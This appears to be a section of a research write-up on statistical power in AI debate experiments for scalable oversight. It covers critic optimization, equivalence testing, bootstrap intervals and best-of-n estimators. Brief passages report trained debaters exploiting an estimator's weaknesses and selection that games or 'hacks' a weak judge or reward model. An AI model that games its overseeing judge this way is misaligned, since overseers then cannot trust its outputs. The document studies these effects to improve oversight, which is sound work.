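Khan, Hughes and colleagues had earlier found a benefit from using selection to strengthen debaters, though they measured success differently. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), they gave two debaters a short story and assigned each of them one of two answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story and saw only the debaters' arguments, along with quotations that a program had checked against the text. To make the debaters more persuasive, the researchers sampled up to 16 arguments per turn and kept the one that another model rated most convincing.

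With the strongest debaters, language-model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. When a single model argued without an opponent, greater persuasiveness made the judge less accurate.

Arnesen and colleagues later found a similar trend with training. They had Llama 3 8B debate copies of itself on questions of the same kind, and used the judge's confidence to decide which of two speeches the model should learn to prefer. The fully trained model won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, compared with 31% for the version that had only imitated transcripts. Judge accuracy rose by 4 points on 433 test questions. Training models to persuade without an opponent produced no such gain.

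Both studies measured whether the judge picked the right answer. The experimenters assigned the answers, so neither debater could learn to propose a better one, and proposer accuracy would have been 50% by design. Both debaters also improved together, so the studies cannot isolate the effect of a better critic. Because the judge could not read the story, a more skilful debater could help just by choosing better quotations. In the mathematics and programming experiments, the judge has the whole problem and solution.

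Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that the improvement came from criticism. After training, their debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story, but judges were just as accurate after a single round of speeches, in which neither side could respond to the other. Judges were 75% accurate when one model argued for both answers without seeing the opposing speeches, compared with 77% for debate.

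Training can also fail outright. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested a protocol in which a prover breaks a claim into smaller ones and an estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks one of these to examine further, ideally the one the estimator is most wrong about. Under the theory's assumptions, honest provers do well. In practice, training produced strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses, or the players settled into uninformative behaviour. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between what the protocol rewards and what gradient-based training can learn, and argue that small models are not the only cause. But both players were 1-billion-parameter models trained for at most 100 iterations, so the experiment can hardly rule out model size as the only cause.

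## How large an effect the experiment could have detected

Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment found no significant gain in proposer accuracy from optimizing the critic. How much this counts against critic optimization depends on how likely an experiment with ten programming questions was to detect a useful gain. If it would usually have missed one, the null result is very weak evidence against critic optimization.

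### Power and the minimum detectable effect

To test for an effect, researchers usually divide the measured uplift by its standard error and call the result significant if the ratio is above 1.96 or below −1.96. When the true uplift is zero, this happens 5% of the time by chance. When the true uplift is δ, the ratio varies around δ/SE, where SE is the standard error. The chance of detecting the uplift, which statisticians call the power of the test, is then approximately

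power = Φ(δ/SE − 1.96)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below x. Power reaches 80% when δ/SE is 1.96 + 0.84, so the minimum detectable effect is 2.80 standard errors.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, derives this formula for two language models that answer the same questions, and solves it for the number of questions needed:

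questions = (2.80 × σ/δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured difference on a single question. Detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many questions.

Even a significant result can come from a test with too little power. In one of Kotawala's examples, two models differ by 0.46 points on a benchmark of 10,042 questions, which is barely significant (p = 0.049). The benchmark has about half the questions needed to detect a gap of that size 80% of the time. When the true effect is exactly at the threshold of significance, half of all repetitions fail to produce a significant result.

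Kotawala also warns against calculating power from the observed effect to argue about whether the effect is real. This only restates the p-value, since any non-significant result will appear to have had power below about 50%. The effect size has to come from outside the data. For critic uplift, 2 points is a reasonable choice, because adding a critic and training it raised peak accuracy by about that much in total in Kenton and colleagues' experiment.

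### Ten questions, worked through

Suppose that each question has a pool of 50 solutions, the proposer is Bo(10), and a solution at any rank is correct with probability p = 0.5. As the formula for the paired difference showed, the noise in critic uplift comes from solutions whose weight changes when the critic is optimized. The overlap between the two sets of weights measures how much stays the same:

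overlap = Σ wᵢw′ᵢ / Σ wᵢ²

It is 1 if the order doesn't change. Both critics give out the same 50 weights and differ only in which solution gets which, so Σ(w′ᵢ − wᵢ)² equals 2(1 − overlap) Σ wᵢ². The sum Σ wᵢ² is 1 divided by the effective sample size of 9.5, which gives

variance of uplift on one question = p(1 − p) × 2(1 − overlap)/9.5

With 50% overlap, the variance is 0.026, so the standard error is 16 points for one question and 5.1 points for the average of ten. The minimum detectable effect for that average is 14 points. With 90% overlap, the standard errors are 7.3 and 2.3 points, and the minimum detectable effect is 6 points.

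Both overlap figures are invented, but simple rearrangements produce them. The overlap is about half if the optimized critic moves the three or four top-ranked solutions to the bottom and leaves the rest in order, and about 90% if it only swaps the top solution with the fifth.

| True critic uplift | Chance of detecting it, half overlap | Chance of detecting it, 90% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 7% | 14% |
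| 5 points | 16% | 59% |
| 10 points | 50% | 99% |
| 15 points | 83% | nearly 100% |
| 20 points | 97% | nearly 100% |

At half overlap, the experiment would give a significant result only 7% of the time if the real uplift were 2 points, hardly more often than if it were zero. Any measured uplift that did reach significance would be at least five times too large, because it would have to be 10 points or more.

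The critic has to be fairly accurate to produce an uplift of 14 points at half overlap. Roughly half of the proposer's weight moves from some solutions to others, so the solutions that gain weight must be correct about 28 percentage points more often than those that lose it, for instance 64% compared with 36%. If those rates were 55% and 45%, accuracy would rise by 5 points, which the experiment would usually fail to detect.

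Ten questions are enough to detect larger effects. By the same reasoning, the minimum detectable effect for moving the proposer from Bo(1) to Bo(10) is 13 points, and Gould and colleagues put the gains from that step at 20–40%. The experiment was large enough to study the proposer, but the effect of optimizing the critic may be several times smaller.

Researchers would need 516 questions to detect a 2-point uplift at 50% overlap, which would cost about $258,000 at $500 per question. At 90% overlap they would need 103 questions, costing about $52,000. The ten LiveCodeBench questions cost about $5,000. Averaging over all 28 questions would lower the minimum detectable effect to about 9 points at 50% overlap and 4 points at 90%, but it would mix programs, proofs and puzzles, and critics may work differently on each.

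Researchers planning such a study can easily lose the factor of 2 in the variance formula. Kotawala checked five power calculators and textbook formulas on a paired comparison that needs 1,028 questions. With three of them, a user who multiplies the sample size for one group by one minus the correlation gets 515. The same mistake here would give 258 questions instead of 516, and a study with 258 questions would find the 2-point uplift only about half the time.

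The minimum detectable effect also depends on how many solutions are correct. If 90% are correct, the minimum at half overlap falls from 14 points to 9, but accuracy can rise by at most 10 points. The critic would have to remove nearly every remaining error for the experiment to reliably detect an improvement.

Measured uplift is biased towards zero, which raises the threshold further. In the earlier invented pool, the experiment would measure a true uplift of 86 points as about 73. If the bias removed the same share here, the true uplift would have to be about 17 points for the measured uplift to reach 14.

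### Uplift that varies between questions

The calculation so far assumes that the true uplift is the same on every question. That is enough to estimate the average uplift on these ten questions, where the only noise comes from the solutions and critiques the model happened to write. But a developer also wants to know about other questions. Kotawala therefore treats the questions in a benchmark as a sample from a larger population, since otherwise the gap on those questions would be a fixed quantity with nothing to test. In the debate experiment, the pools are random even when the questions are fixed, so sampling the questions adds a second source of noise.

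If the true uplift has a standard deviation of τ between questions, the variance of the average over Q questions is (σ² + τ²)/Q.

| Standard deviation of true uplift (τ) | Minimum detectable effect with ten questions, half overlap | The same, 90% overlap | Questions needed to detect 2 points, half overlap | The same, 90% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 14 points | 6 points | 516 | 103 |
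| 10 points | 17 points | 11 points | 712 | 299 |
| 20 points | 23 points | 19 points | 1,300 | 887 |

A standard deviation of 10 points is plausible, and it is close to that of the earlier invented pattern with gains on five questions and a large loss on one. Variation this large matters most when overlap is high. At 90% overlap, it nearly doubles the minimum detectable effect and almost triples the number of questions needed.

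The low figure of 6 points is realistic only if the optimized critic changes the order very little and has a similar effect on every question. Gould and colleagues saw accuracy rise on five LiveCodeBench questions and fall on another. Part of that spread is noise, but if even half of it is real, an experiment with ten questions can reliably detect only uplifts well over 6 points.

### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

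Researchers need an equivalence test to support the claim that optimizing the critic adds little, because failing to find a useful gain doesn't rule one out.

Before looking at the data, the researchers choose a margin Δ, the smallest uplift that would matter in practice. They then run two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the true uplift is +Δ or more and one of the hypothesis that it is −Δ or less. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the researchers conclude that the uplift is too small to matter. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% at one end.

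With a margin of 5 points, a 90% interval from −1 to +2 supports the claim that the critic adds little. An interval from −4 to +12 is inconclusive, although both results would be "not significant" in an ordinary test. An interval from +1 to +3 shows a real uplift that is too small to matter.

An experiment with ten questions can't pass such a test at half overlap. The 90% interval would extend 8.4 points on either side of the estimate, so even a measured uplift of zero wouldn't rule out a gain of 8 points. At 90% overlap the interval would extend 3.8 points, and the experiment could pass if the measured uplift were within 1.2 points of zero.

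An equivalence test with a 5-point margin needs fewer questions than a test to detect a 2-point uplift, because the margin is wider. If the true uplift is zero on every question, the equivalence test has an 80% chance of success with 90 questions at half overlap, or 18 at 90% overlap. With a between-question standard deviation of 10 points, it needs 124 and 52. A developer who only wants to know whether critic training is worthwhile can drop the test against harm, since a harmful critic is also not worth training. That reduces the original 90 and 18 questions to 65 and 13.

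Gould and colleagues set no margin and tested only whether the effect differed from zero. Their result therefore cannot support Kenton and colleagues' summary, "adds little", unless its intervals happen to be narrow.

### What the published intervals can show

A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the minimum detectable effect is about 0.71 times the interval's width. For ten questions with the same true uplift, the illustration predicts an interval 20 points wide at half overlap and 9 points wide at 90%. Readers can compare these widths with the intervals that Gould and colleagues chart for LiveCodeBench with rebuttals.

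Gould and colleagues compare protocols across all three task collections with error bars on each protocol's accuracy. Those bars are a poor guide to the difference between protocols. In the illustration, each accuracy has a standard error of 16 points per question, but at 90% overlap the paired difference has a standard error of only 7 points. Two error bars can therefore overlap heavily even when a paired comparison would show a clear uplift.

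The conversion also relies on Gould and colleagues' bootstrap over questions, solutions and critiques. A bootstrap interval can be too narrow or too wide with data like these.

#### Too few questions

With only ten questions, bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known true accuracies, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true value. On small benchmarks, both the bootstrap and the usual normal-theory intervals contained it too rarely, including in paired comparisons of two models. Even with 100 questions, a nominal 95% normal-theory interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

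Bowyer and colleagues instead recommend Bayesian intervals, which had close to the right coverage at every sample size. Their method for paired comparisons assumes that each model gets each question either right or wrong. Critic uplift on a question is a difference between two weighted averages, so a researcher would have to adapt the method before using it here.

Questions that resemble each other make the problem worse. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends standard errors that account for groups of related questions, such as several about one passage. But these corrections also need many groups. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this with school mathematics problems generated from templates. The score on a hundred problems had a standard deviation of 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates, compared with 2.7 when they came from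 a hundred. With ten templates, 95% intervals from a bootstrap that resampled whole templates covered the true score 85% of the time.

In the debate experiment, each question corresponds to a template, and its 50 solutions correspond to the related items. Ten questions are probably not quite as bad as Qiu's ten templates, which were split among three difficulty levels, leaving only three or four per level to redraw. If uplift follows a bell curve across questions and the bootstrap redraws only the questions, a nominal 95% interval for ten questions covers the true value about 90% of the time. It would have to be about a fifth wider to reach 95%. Estimating the standard error from the same ten questions also raises the minimum detectable effect at half overlap from 14 points to 16.

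#### Noise counted more than once

Redrawing at every level has the opposite effect. In *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, Owen (2007) studied tables such as film ratings, where each entry belongs to a viewer and a film. If a researcher redraws the viewers and films independently, the noise specific to individual ratings enters the estimated variance three times. Owen considers the resulting overestimate mild unless that noise dominates. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) studies the same strategy for data with more than two such factors.

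The debate tree has a different structure, because each critique belongs to only one solution and each solution to only one question, but the bootstrap overcounts noise in a similar way. The uplift measured on a question already depends on which 50 solutions the model happened to write, so redrawing the questions counts that luck once. Redrawing the solutions within each question counts it again. The bootstrap also redraws the critiques, so it counts luck in the critiques three times.

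The illustration shows how large the overcount can be for the luck in the solutions alone. At half overlap, the true standard error for ten questions with the same uplift is 5.1 points, while a bootstrap over questions and solutions gives about 7.0. If the true uplift has a standard deviation of 10 points between questions, the figures are 6.0 and 7.7. In both cases, the bootstrap intervals would be wider than necessary, even after allowing for the small number of questions. If that standard deviation is 30 points, the overcount is only about 6%, which is not enough to make up for the small number of questions, and the intervals would be too narrow.

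Shah and Li advise redrawing each prompt together with its whole pool, which avoids the overcount but doesn't solve the problem of having only ten prompts.

#### Redrawing the best sample

A bootstrap is also awkward when the result depends on the best few samples. A redrawn pool of 50 solutions omits the top-ranked one with probability (1 − 1/50)^50, or 36%, contains it once with probability 37%, and contains it at least twice with probability 26%. At Bo(10), that solution's weight is zero in the first case, 18% in the second, and 34% or more in the third.

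The bootstrap fails for the maximum of a sample because no redrawn sample can have a higher maximum than the original, and most have the same one. The problem is much milder for Bo(10) from a pool of 50, which spreads its weight over about ten solutions. The top solution's average weight over the redrawn pools is 17%, close to the original 18%.

The same omission can have a larger effect among the critiques. In the earlier example, one successful critique among 50 lowers a wrong solution's value under a Bo(10) critic from 0.59 to 0.48. If the correct solutions have a value of 0.50, the wrong solution then ranks just below them. In the 36% of redrawn pools that omit that critique, the wrong solution's value returns to 0.59 and it ranks above all the correct ones, so the measured uplift changes sharply between redraws.

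If the original pool contains no successful critique, the solution keeps its value of 0.59 in every redrawn pool. It therefore looks stable, even though a new set of 50 critiques might well include a counterexample. The bootstrap thus overestimates the noise for some solutions and misses it entirely for others.

These errors don't cancel predictably. If most of the variation comes from the pools, the overcount is probably the larger error, and the experiment was somewhat more sensitive than its intervals suggest. If most of it comes from real differences between questions, the experiment was less sensitive than they suggest. Either way, an experiment with ten questions is far from able to detect an effect of 2 points reliably.

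### A null result with narrower intervals

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal), a study of adding a critic, shows how much more informative a null result can be with many questions. It compares debate with consultancy, in which the proposer has no opponent, on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The study does not estimate critic uplift, because the critic could agree with the proposer and the study measured the judge's verdicts rather than proposer accuracy.

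The measure is macro-F1. An F1 score combines the fraction of the judge's approvals that are right with the fraction of correct solutions it approves. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent one for incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | 95% interval | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
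| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 10.5 to 17.8 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 6.1 to 22.7 | 11.9 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 6.2 to 25.8 | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | −0.9 to 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | −3.4 to 3.1 | 4.6 |

The last column applies the factor of 0.71 to the published intervals. For the two null results, it matches the power calculation in the paper's appendix, which gives 0.033 and 0.046 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain in the first row depended on how the judge's prompt was worded and fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

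Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal say that the two null results are "not formally equivalent to zero", and read them as ruling out gains of more than about 3 to 5 points. This is roughly right, but it should rest on the confidence intervals, which show the values the data leave open, rather than on the minimum detectable effect, which is the size of effect a test like this would usually find. For the gpt-oss pair, the interval extends to 3.7 points, above the minimum detectable effect of 3.3. The narrower 90% intervals run from about −0.5 to 3.3 for gpt-oss and from −2.9 to 2.5 for the smaller Qwen pair, so both results would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points. That would be weaker evidence than a planned test, because the researchers did not set a margin in advance.

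The test on the logic puzzles was much less sensitive. With 120 puzzles, the minimum detectable effect was 12 to 14 points, about the same as for ten questions at half overlap in the illustration. The gains from debate were still large enough to be significant. If the true gain had been 5 points, the test would have missed it nearly four times out of five, and the pair of models might have been counted as another failure.

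There were enough programming problems to detect a small effect. When the larger Qwen3.5-122B replaced Qwen3.5-35B as the judge, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3 (interval 0.8 to 5.8). The larger judge was already good at assessing solutions alone, so the critic had less to add.

Each of these problems provides far less information than a question in the debate tree. The intervals for code imply noise of roughly 35 to 60 points per problem, compared with 16 per question at half overlap, although the two measures differ. But there are almost a hundred times as many problems as questions, which more than makes up for the extra noise.

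Because noise cannot easily explain the two null results, the researchers looked for a cause in the debates themselves. They conclude that debate needs a critic that classifies solutions better than the unaided judge does, and a judge that checks the critic's claims. In both failed pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge, slightly worse with gpt-oss and 0.7 points better with the smaller Qwen models. The judges also checked less once a critic had spoken. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had itself worked through the solution in 67–82% of cases without a critic but only 16–31% with one. In the three successful pairs, the judges did so in 78–100% of cases in every format.

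The researchers describe these as failures to use the critic's signal, rather than failures to receive it. That fits poorly with their other finding, because a critic no better than the judge provides little useful signal. Both conditions failed together in both pairs, so we can't tell from the data which one mattered. The researchers call their explanation a hypothesis because it rests on five pairs of models.

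If this is correct, it could apply to optimized critics too. With a judge that doesn't check critiques, critic uplift could be close to zero, and an experiment with 500 questions would also fail to detect it.

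## Whether larger pools or better estimators would settle it

The debate experiment used only ten programming questions, so it would probably have missed a gain of a few points from the critic. A better experiment could use more solutions, more critiques, more questions or a different estimator, but each reduces a different part of the error.

### More solutions or more questions

As before, the average uplift over Q questions has the variance

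(between-question variance + within-question variance) / Q

A larger pool reduces only the within-question part, which comes from the luck of sampling, while adding questions reduces both.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the noise of ordinary benchmarks in the same way and measures both parts for many pairs of models. The within-question part was usually larger, so averaging several answers per question reduced the noise a lot. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models with about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test. A paired test lowers this to 8 points, and averaging as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

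Wang also finds that the variance of the difference between two models is usually close to the variance of a single model's score. If the two models have equal variances, this implies a correlation of about one half. This partly supports the half-overlap figure used earlier, although the correlation may well be higher for one proposer facing two versions of the same critic than for two different models.

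Suppose a team has $50,000. With 50 critiques per solution and 20 rebuttals per critique, each solution costs about $10, so the team can afford 5,000 solutions. The table shows the minimum detectable effect (2.80 standard errors) for different ways of dividing them. It assumes a Bo(10) proposer, half overlap, and solutions that are correct half the time. The last three columns use different standard deviations for the true uplift between questions.

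| Solutions per question | Questions | Effective sample size per question | No variation | 10 points | 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 1.0 | 6.3 points | 6.4 points | 6.7 points |
| 20 | 250 | 2.9 | 5.2 points | 5.5 points | 6.3 points |
| 50 | 100 | 8.6 | 4.8 points | 5.5 points | 7.4 points |
| 500 | 10 | 94 | 4.6 points | 10.0 points | 18.3 points |

For example, with 20 solutions per question, the within-question variance is 0.25/2.9, or 0.085. A standard deviation of 10 points between questions adds 0.01. Dividing the sum by 250 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.95 points, for a minimum detectable effect of 5.5 points.

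These figures are based on subsets of ten different solutions. Drawing with replacement would make the rows hard to compare, because Bo(10) would then be only as strong as Bo(6.4) on fresh solutions for a pool of 10, and Bo(7.9) for a pool of 20.

A pool of 10 wastes samples because it contains only one subset of ten. The team pays for 5,000 solutions but uses the labels of only 500 winners. With pools of 50, the same money buys the equivalent of 864 labels, and the limit for any pool size is 950. Pools of 50 therefore achieve most of the possible gain. With a standard deviation of 10 points between questions, the best pool size is about 30, but 20 and 50 are nearly as good.

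Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment could not settle the issue by enlarging the pools for their ten LiveCodeBench questions. As the last row shows, if the true uplift varies by 10 points between questions, even infinitely large pools would leave a minimum detectable effect of about 9 points.

More questions cannot remove an error that all questions share, such as the effect of a particular prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates the variance due to prompt wording from the variance due to test items. If the uplift varied by 3 points between equally reasonable critic prompts, an experiment with one prompt would have an error of about that size however many questions it used, and only trying several prompts would reduce it.

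### More critiques per solution

Adding more questions also cannot remove the bias towards zero that a small pool of critiques causes. In the earlier invented example, 50 critiques per solution made the measured uplift about 13 points too low. It would be about 7 points too low with 100 critiques and less than 2 points too low with 200.

Critiques are expensive mainly because each one comes with 20 rebuttals. Without rebuttals, a question with 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each takes 2,550 calls and costs about $25 instead of $500. The same budget would cover twenty times as many questions or far more critiques. But the only hint of a benefit from optimizing the critic came from debates with rebuttals, so dropping them might remove the effect. Measuring critic uplift doesn't require optimizing the rebuttals, so a few per critique would be a reasonable compromise.

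### What a lower-variance estimator can do

Researchers can also change the best-of-n formula without collecting new data. Dodge and colleagues compared three ways of estimating the highest score in n training runs from a larger set of B runs. Two are the familiar rules of drawing with replacement and counting subsets of different runs. The third counts every collection of n runs in which runs may repeat and order doesn't matter. With a pool of 50 and n = 10, the third rule would give the top solution a weight of 17%, compared with 18% when drawing with replacement and 20% when counting subsets.

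The first test of the rules used 10,000 simulated sets of 30 accuracies, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.07. It compared each rule's estimates with the true expected maximum. Counting subsets was unbiased but had the highest variance. The new rule had the lowest variance and the largest bias. Drawing with replacement had the lowest mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias.

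Dodge and colleagues then looked at how often each rule would lead a researcher to choose the worse of two models. They trained a convolutional network and a simpler linear model 100 times each, with random settings, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. On the full data, all three rules ranked the convolutional network higher. Next, they drew 50,000 smaller sets of 15 to 30 runs and counted how often each rule reversed that ranking. The unbiased rule reversed it most often. Drawing with replacement had the fewest errors overall, so they recommend that rule, which Gould and colleagues also use.

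This test put the unbiased rule, counting subsets, at an unusual disadvantage because it set n equal to the number of runs, where that rule just returns the best run. In a pool of 50 with n = 10, switching to the biased rule, drawing with replacement, only reduces the standard error of uplift on one question from 17 to 16 points. The choice matters more in a pool of 20, but there the biased rule also measures noticeably weaker selection.

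In debate, the bias can go either way, so a researcher can't assume that the estimate is conservative. In Dodge and colleagues' experiments, the score that picks the winner is also the result, so weaker selection always gives a lower estimate. In debate, the judge's score picks the solution, but the result is accuracy. If stronger selection increases judge hacking, accuracy falls as n grows, and an estimator that selects too weakly will overestimate it. Part of the bias cancels in a comparison between two critics, because the same rule applies to both.

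### Soft best-of-n

Another way to reduce the noise is to spread the weight over more solutions. In soft best-of-n, the selector picks a solution at random, with higher-scoring solutions more likely to win. Applied to a whole stored pool, solution i with value vᵢ gets the weight

exp(βvᵢ) / Σ exp(βvⱼ)

When β is zero, all solutions have equal weight, and as β grows, the highest-scoring solution takes nearly all of it.

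The lower noise comes mostly from selecting less strongly. Suppose the values of 50 solutions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With β = 10, the effective sample size is 10, about the same as for Bo(10). With β = 5, the effective sample size doubles to 20, but the average selected solution beats 81% of the pool instead of 90%. Ordinary best-of-n with n = 4 selects about as strongly as β = 5 and has an effective sample size of 22.

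Soft selection also estimates a different policy, and its critic uplift can be much smaller. In the invented pool with ten persuasive wrong solutions, optimizing the critic raised a Bo(10) proposer's accuracy from 11% to 97%. With soft selection at β = 10, the same change would raise accuracy from 43% to 81%. The softer proposer gives substantial weight to correct solutions even when they rank slightly below the wrong ones, so it gains less when the critic reverses that order.

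This different policy may be closer to what training produces. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, which introduced the method, proves that it approaches the solution of reinforcement learning with a penalty on drift, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. A team that wants to predict training could therefore choose soft selection, but it would have to fix β before seeing the results. Choosing β afterwards would give the team another way to find a favourable uplift.

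Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, tested whether soft selection reduces reward hacking. They generated answers with a model of about 1 billion parameters, selected among them with either a strong or a weak reward model, and used a language-model judge in place of the true reward. With the weak reward model, ordinary best-of-N got worse when N was large, and soft selection limited the decline. In their theory, too, an intermediate β can be best when the reward model makes errors. They measured the quality of the selected answers but did not test whether soft selection gives more precise estimates from a small pool.

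### Fitting the upper tail

Tail fitting assumes that the highest scores follow a curve of known form, fits that curve to the top scores in the pool, and uses it to predict the top scores in a larger pool.

Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, assume that the upper tail follows a normal distribution. They take the top tenth of the scores, find the normal distribution whose top tenth would have the same mean and variance, and calculate its expected maximum for N draws. For two sets of 5,000 scores, a normal distribution fitted the top fifth better (R² of 0.996 and 0.999) than the whole distribution (0.985 and 0.971).

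Li and colleagues then used these predictions to decide which partly written answers to continue. With the same number of samples, this method found higher-scoring answers than best-of-N on problems from three mathematics competitions. With 1,000 samples per problem and a small model, its total reward on AIME 2024 was 120, compared with 93 for best-of-N. But they measured success by the reward model's scores and didn't report whether the answers were correct.

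For the debate experiment, such a fit could at most improve the estimate of the win rate, because a curve fitted to the judge's scores doesn't measure how often the highest-scoring solutions are correct. The fit would also have little data. The top tenth of a pool of 50 is five solutions, and ten fresh draws would miss the top tenth of the distribution 35% of the time. The method is meant for much stronger selection than Bo(10).

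The shape of the tail is also uncertain. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead assumes that the logarithm of the share of outputs above a given score falls linearly with that score. It finds that the resulting forecasts are often accurate, but warns that the data may not reach far enough into the tail. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that the linear assumption is wrong for normal, lognormal, Pareto and bounded tails. The normal and linear assumptions therefore can't both be exactly right, and five solutions are too few to choose between them.

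The judge's scores in the debate experiment lie between 0 and 1. *Web Scale on a Budget* (2026), which also uses bounded scores, estimates how often a search system ranks a wrong document above the right one. It fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which scores exceed a high threshold, much as engineers use past floods to estimate a hundred-year flood. Because the scores have a maximum, the fit must exclude tails that fall off as slowly as a power law. The bound makes the extrapolation safer but doesn't supply the missing labels.

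To predict accuracy, a researcher has to fit the correct and the wrong solutions separately. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of correct answers follow a bell curve with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers one with μ_w and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises with n and then falls towards zero. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

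n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

Yano and colleagues report that synthetic data and scores from real reward models behaved as the theory predicts. They also use an estimate of n* to stop sampling early.

A small pool gives an unreliable estimate of this point, n*. Suppose the means differ by 1 and σ_c is 1. Then n* is about 7 if σ_w is 1.5 and about 260 if σ_w is 1.3. A standard deviation estimated from 25 solutions is typically off by about 14%, which is enough to confuse the two cases. The formula is also an approximation that is accurate only for large n.

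Their theory also explains why results under weak selection can mislead. Going from one sample to two raises accuracy exactly when a random correct answer is more likely than not to outscore a random wrong one. A pool of 50 contains hundreds of pairs of correct and wrong answers, so the estimate of this probability is fairly precise. But the probability depends on typical solutions, whereas accuracy under strong selection depends on the few that score highest.

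### Harder questions

Gould and colleagues suggest two ways to find out whether critic optimization helps. One is to use harder questions.

Harder questions would give an optimized critic more to correct, but only if the model still produces enough correct solutions. A Bo(10) proposer with a perfect judge would be right 89% of the time if 20% of solutions are correct, but only 40% if 5% are. Very hard questions also need larger pools. Wang argues that using harder questions cannot yet make up for having few of them.

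The critic also has to be able to find the flaws. If it is no better than the judge at recognizing correct answers, selecting among its critiques may only make the judge's errors worse. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found no benefit from debate in that situation.

Researchers would need a separate pilot sample to find questions where the unoptimized critic often fails but some of its critiques expose the flaw. If they choose questions because the unoptimized critic did badly in the main pool, some of those bad results will be due to luck. At half overlap, the optimized critic shares only about half of that bad luck, so if luck lowers accuracy with the unoptimized critic by 10 points, it lowers accuracy with the optimized critic by about 5 and creates a false uplift of 5 points.

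A critic might also help a weaker judge more. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge in their training experiment, its verdicts stayed more reliable with a critic than without one, and adding a rebuttal helped further. With the rebuttal, the proposer became almost as accurate as it did with the normal judge and a critique alone. This shows that adding rounds to a debate helps, but it doesn't show that optimizing the critic does.

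### Stronger selection by the proposer

The other suggestion is to optimize the proposer until the unoptimized critic fails. This could enlarge the effect considerably.

Raising n would increase the noise unless the pool grew with it. At Bo(50), a pool of 50 has an effective sample size of about 2. Keeping that at 9.5, its value at Bo(10), would take about 240 solutions per question, or 480 at Bo(100). At $10 per solution, that would cost about $2,400 or $4,800 per question. Even Bo(100) moves the proposer only 3.6 nats from the original model, much less than reinforcement learning typically does.

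*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows why extrapolating from small pools to larger ones is risky even with a perfect judge. If researchers sample each problem n times, the counts of correct answers determine only the average success rate across problems, the average squared rate, and so on up to the nth power. Success with more than n samples depends on higher powers, so any forecast needs an assumption about how difficulty varies, no matter how many problems the researchers test.

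Some forecasts can still be useful. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) tested several ways of predicting pass@k on 100 to 200 problems per collection, each with 10,000 recorded attempts. Straight-line fits on logarithmic axes often predicted success rates above 100%, and an earlier method that fitted the distribution of difficulty gave estimates that were consistently too low for large k. The paper's own method came closest. But pass@k can only rise with more samples, while a proposer's accuracy under an imperfect judge can start to fall without warning.

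Measuring uplift may require fewer samples if the proposer is trained against a frozen critic, because a pool of 50 would then contain enough solutions that exploit that critic.

### A test that could separate the three views

A decisive experiment could use programming problems, because optimizing the critic seemed most promising there. The debater should have open weights so that the researchers can train it too. They would first write 20 solutions to each candidate problem and keep 400 problems for which between 10% and 60% of the solutions were correct. They would then discard those solutions and build a new tree for each problem.

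The experiment would compare a Bo(10) critic with a Bo(1) critic on the same tree. The main outcome would be the accuracy of a Bo(10) proposer, calculated by counting subsets. Each tree would have 50 solutions, 100 critiques per solution and two rebuttals per critique, with no selection among the rebuttals. One rebuttal would help decide which critique the critic selects, and the other would supply that critique's score, so the critic couldn't benefit from choosing critiques that happened to get a poor reply. The researchers would then swap the two rebuttals' roles and average the results. They would also divide the problems among four critic prompts, so that the result didn't depend on a single wording.

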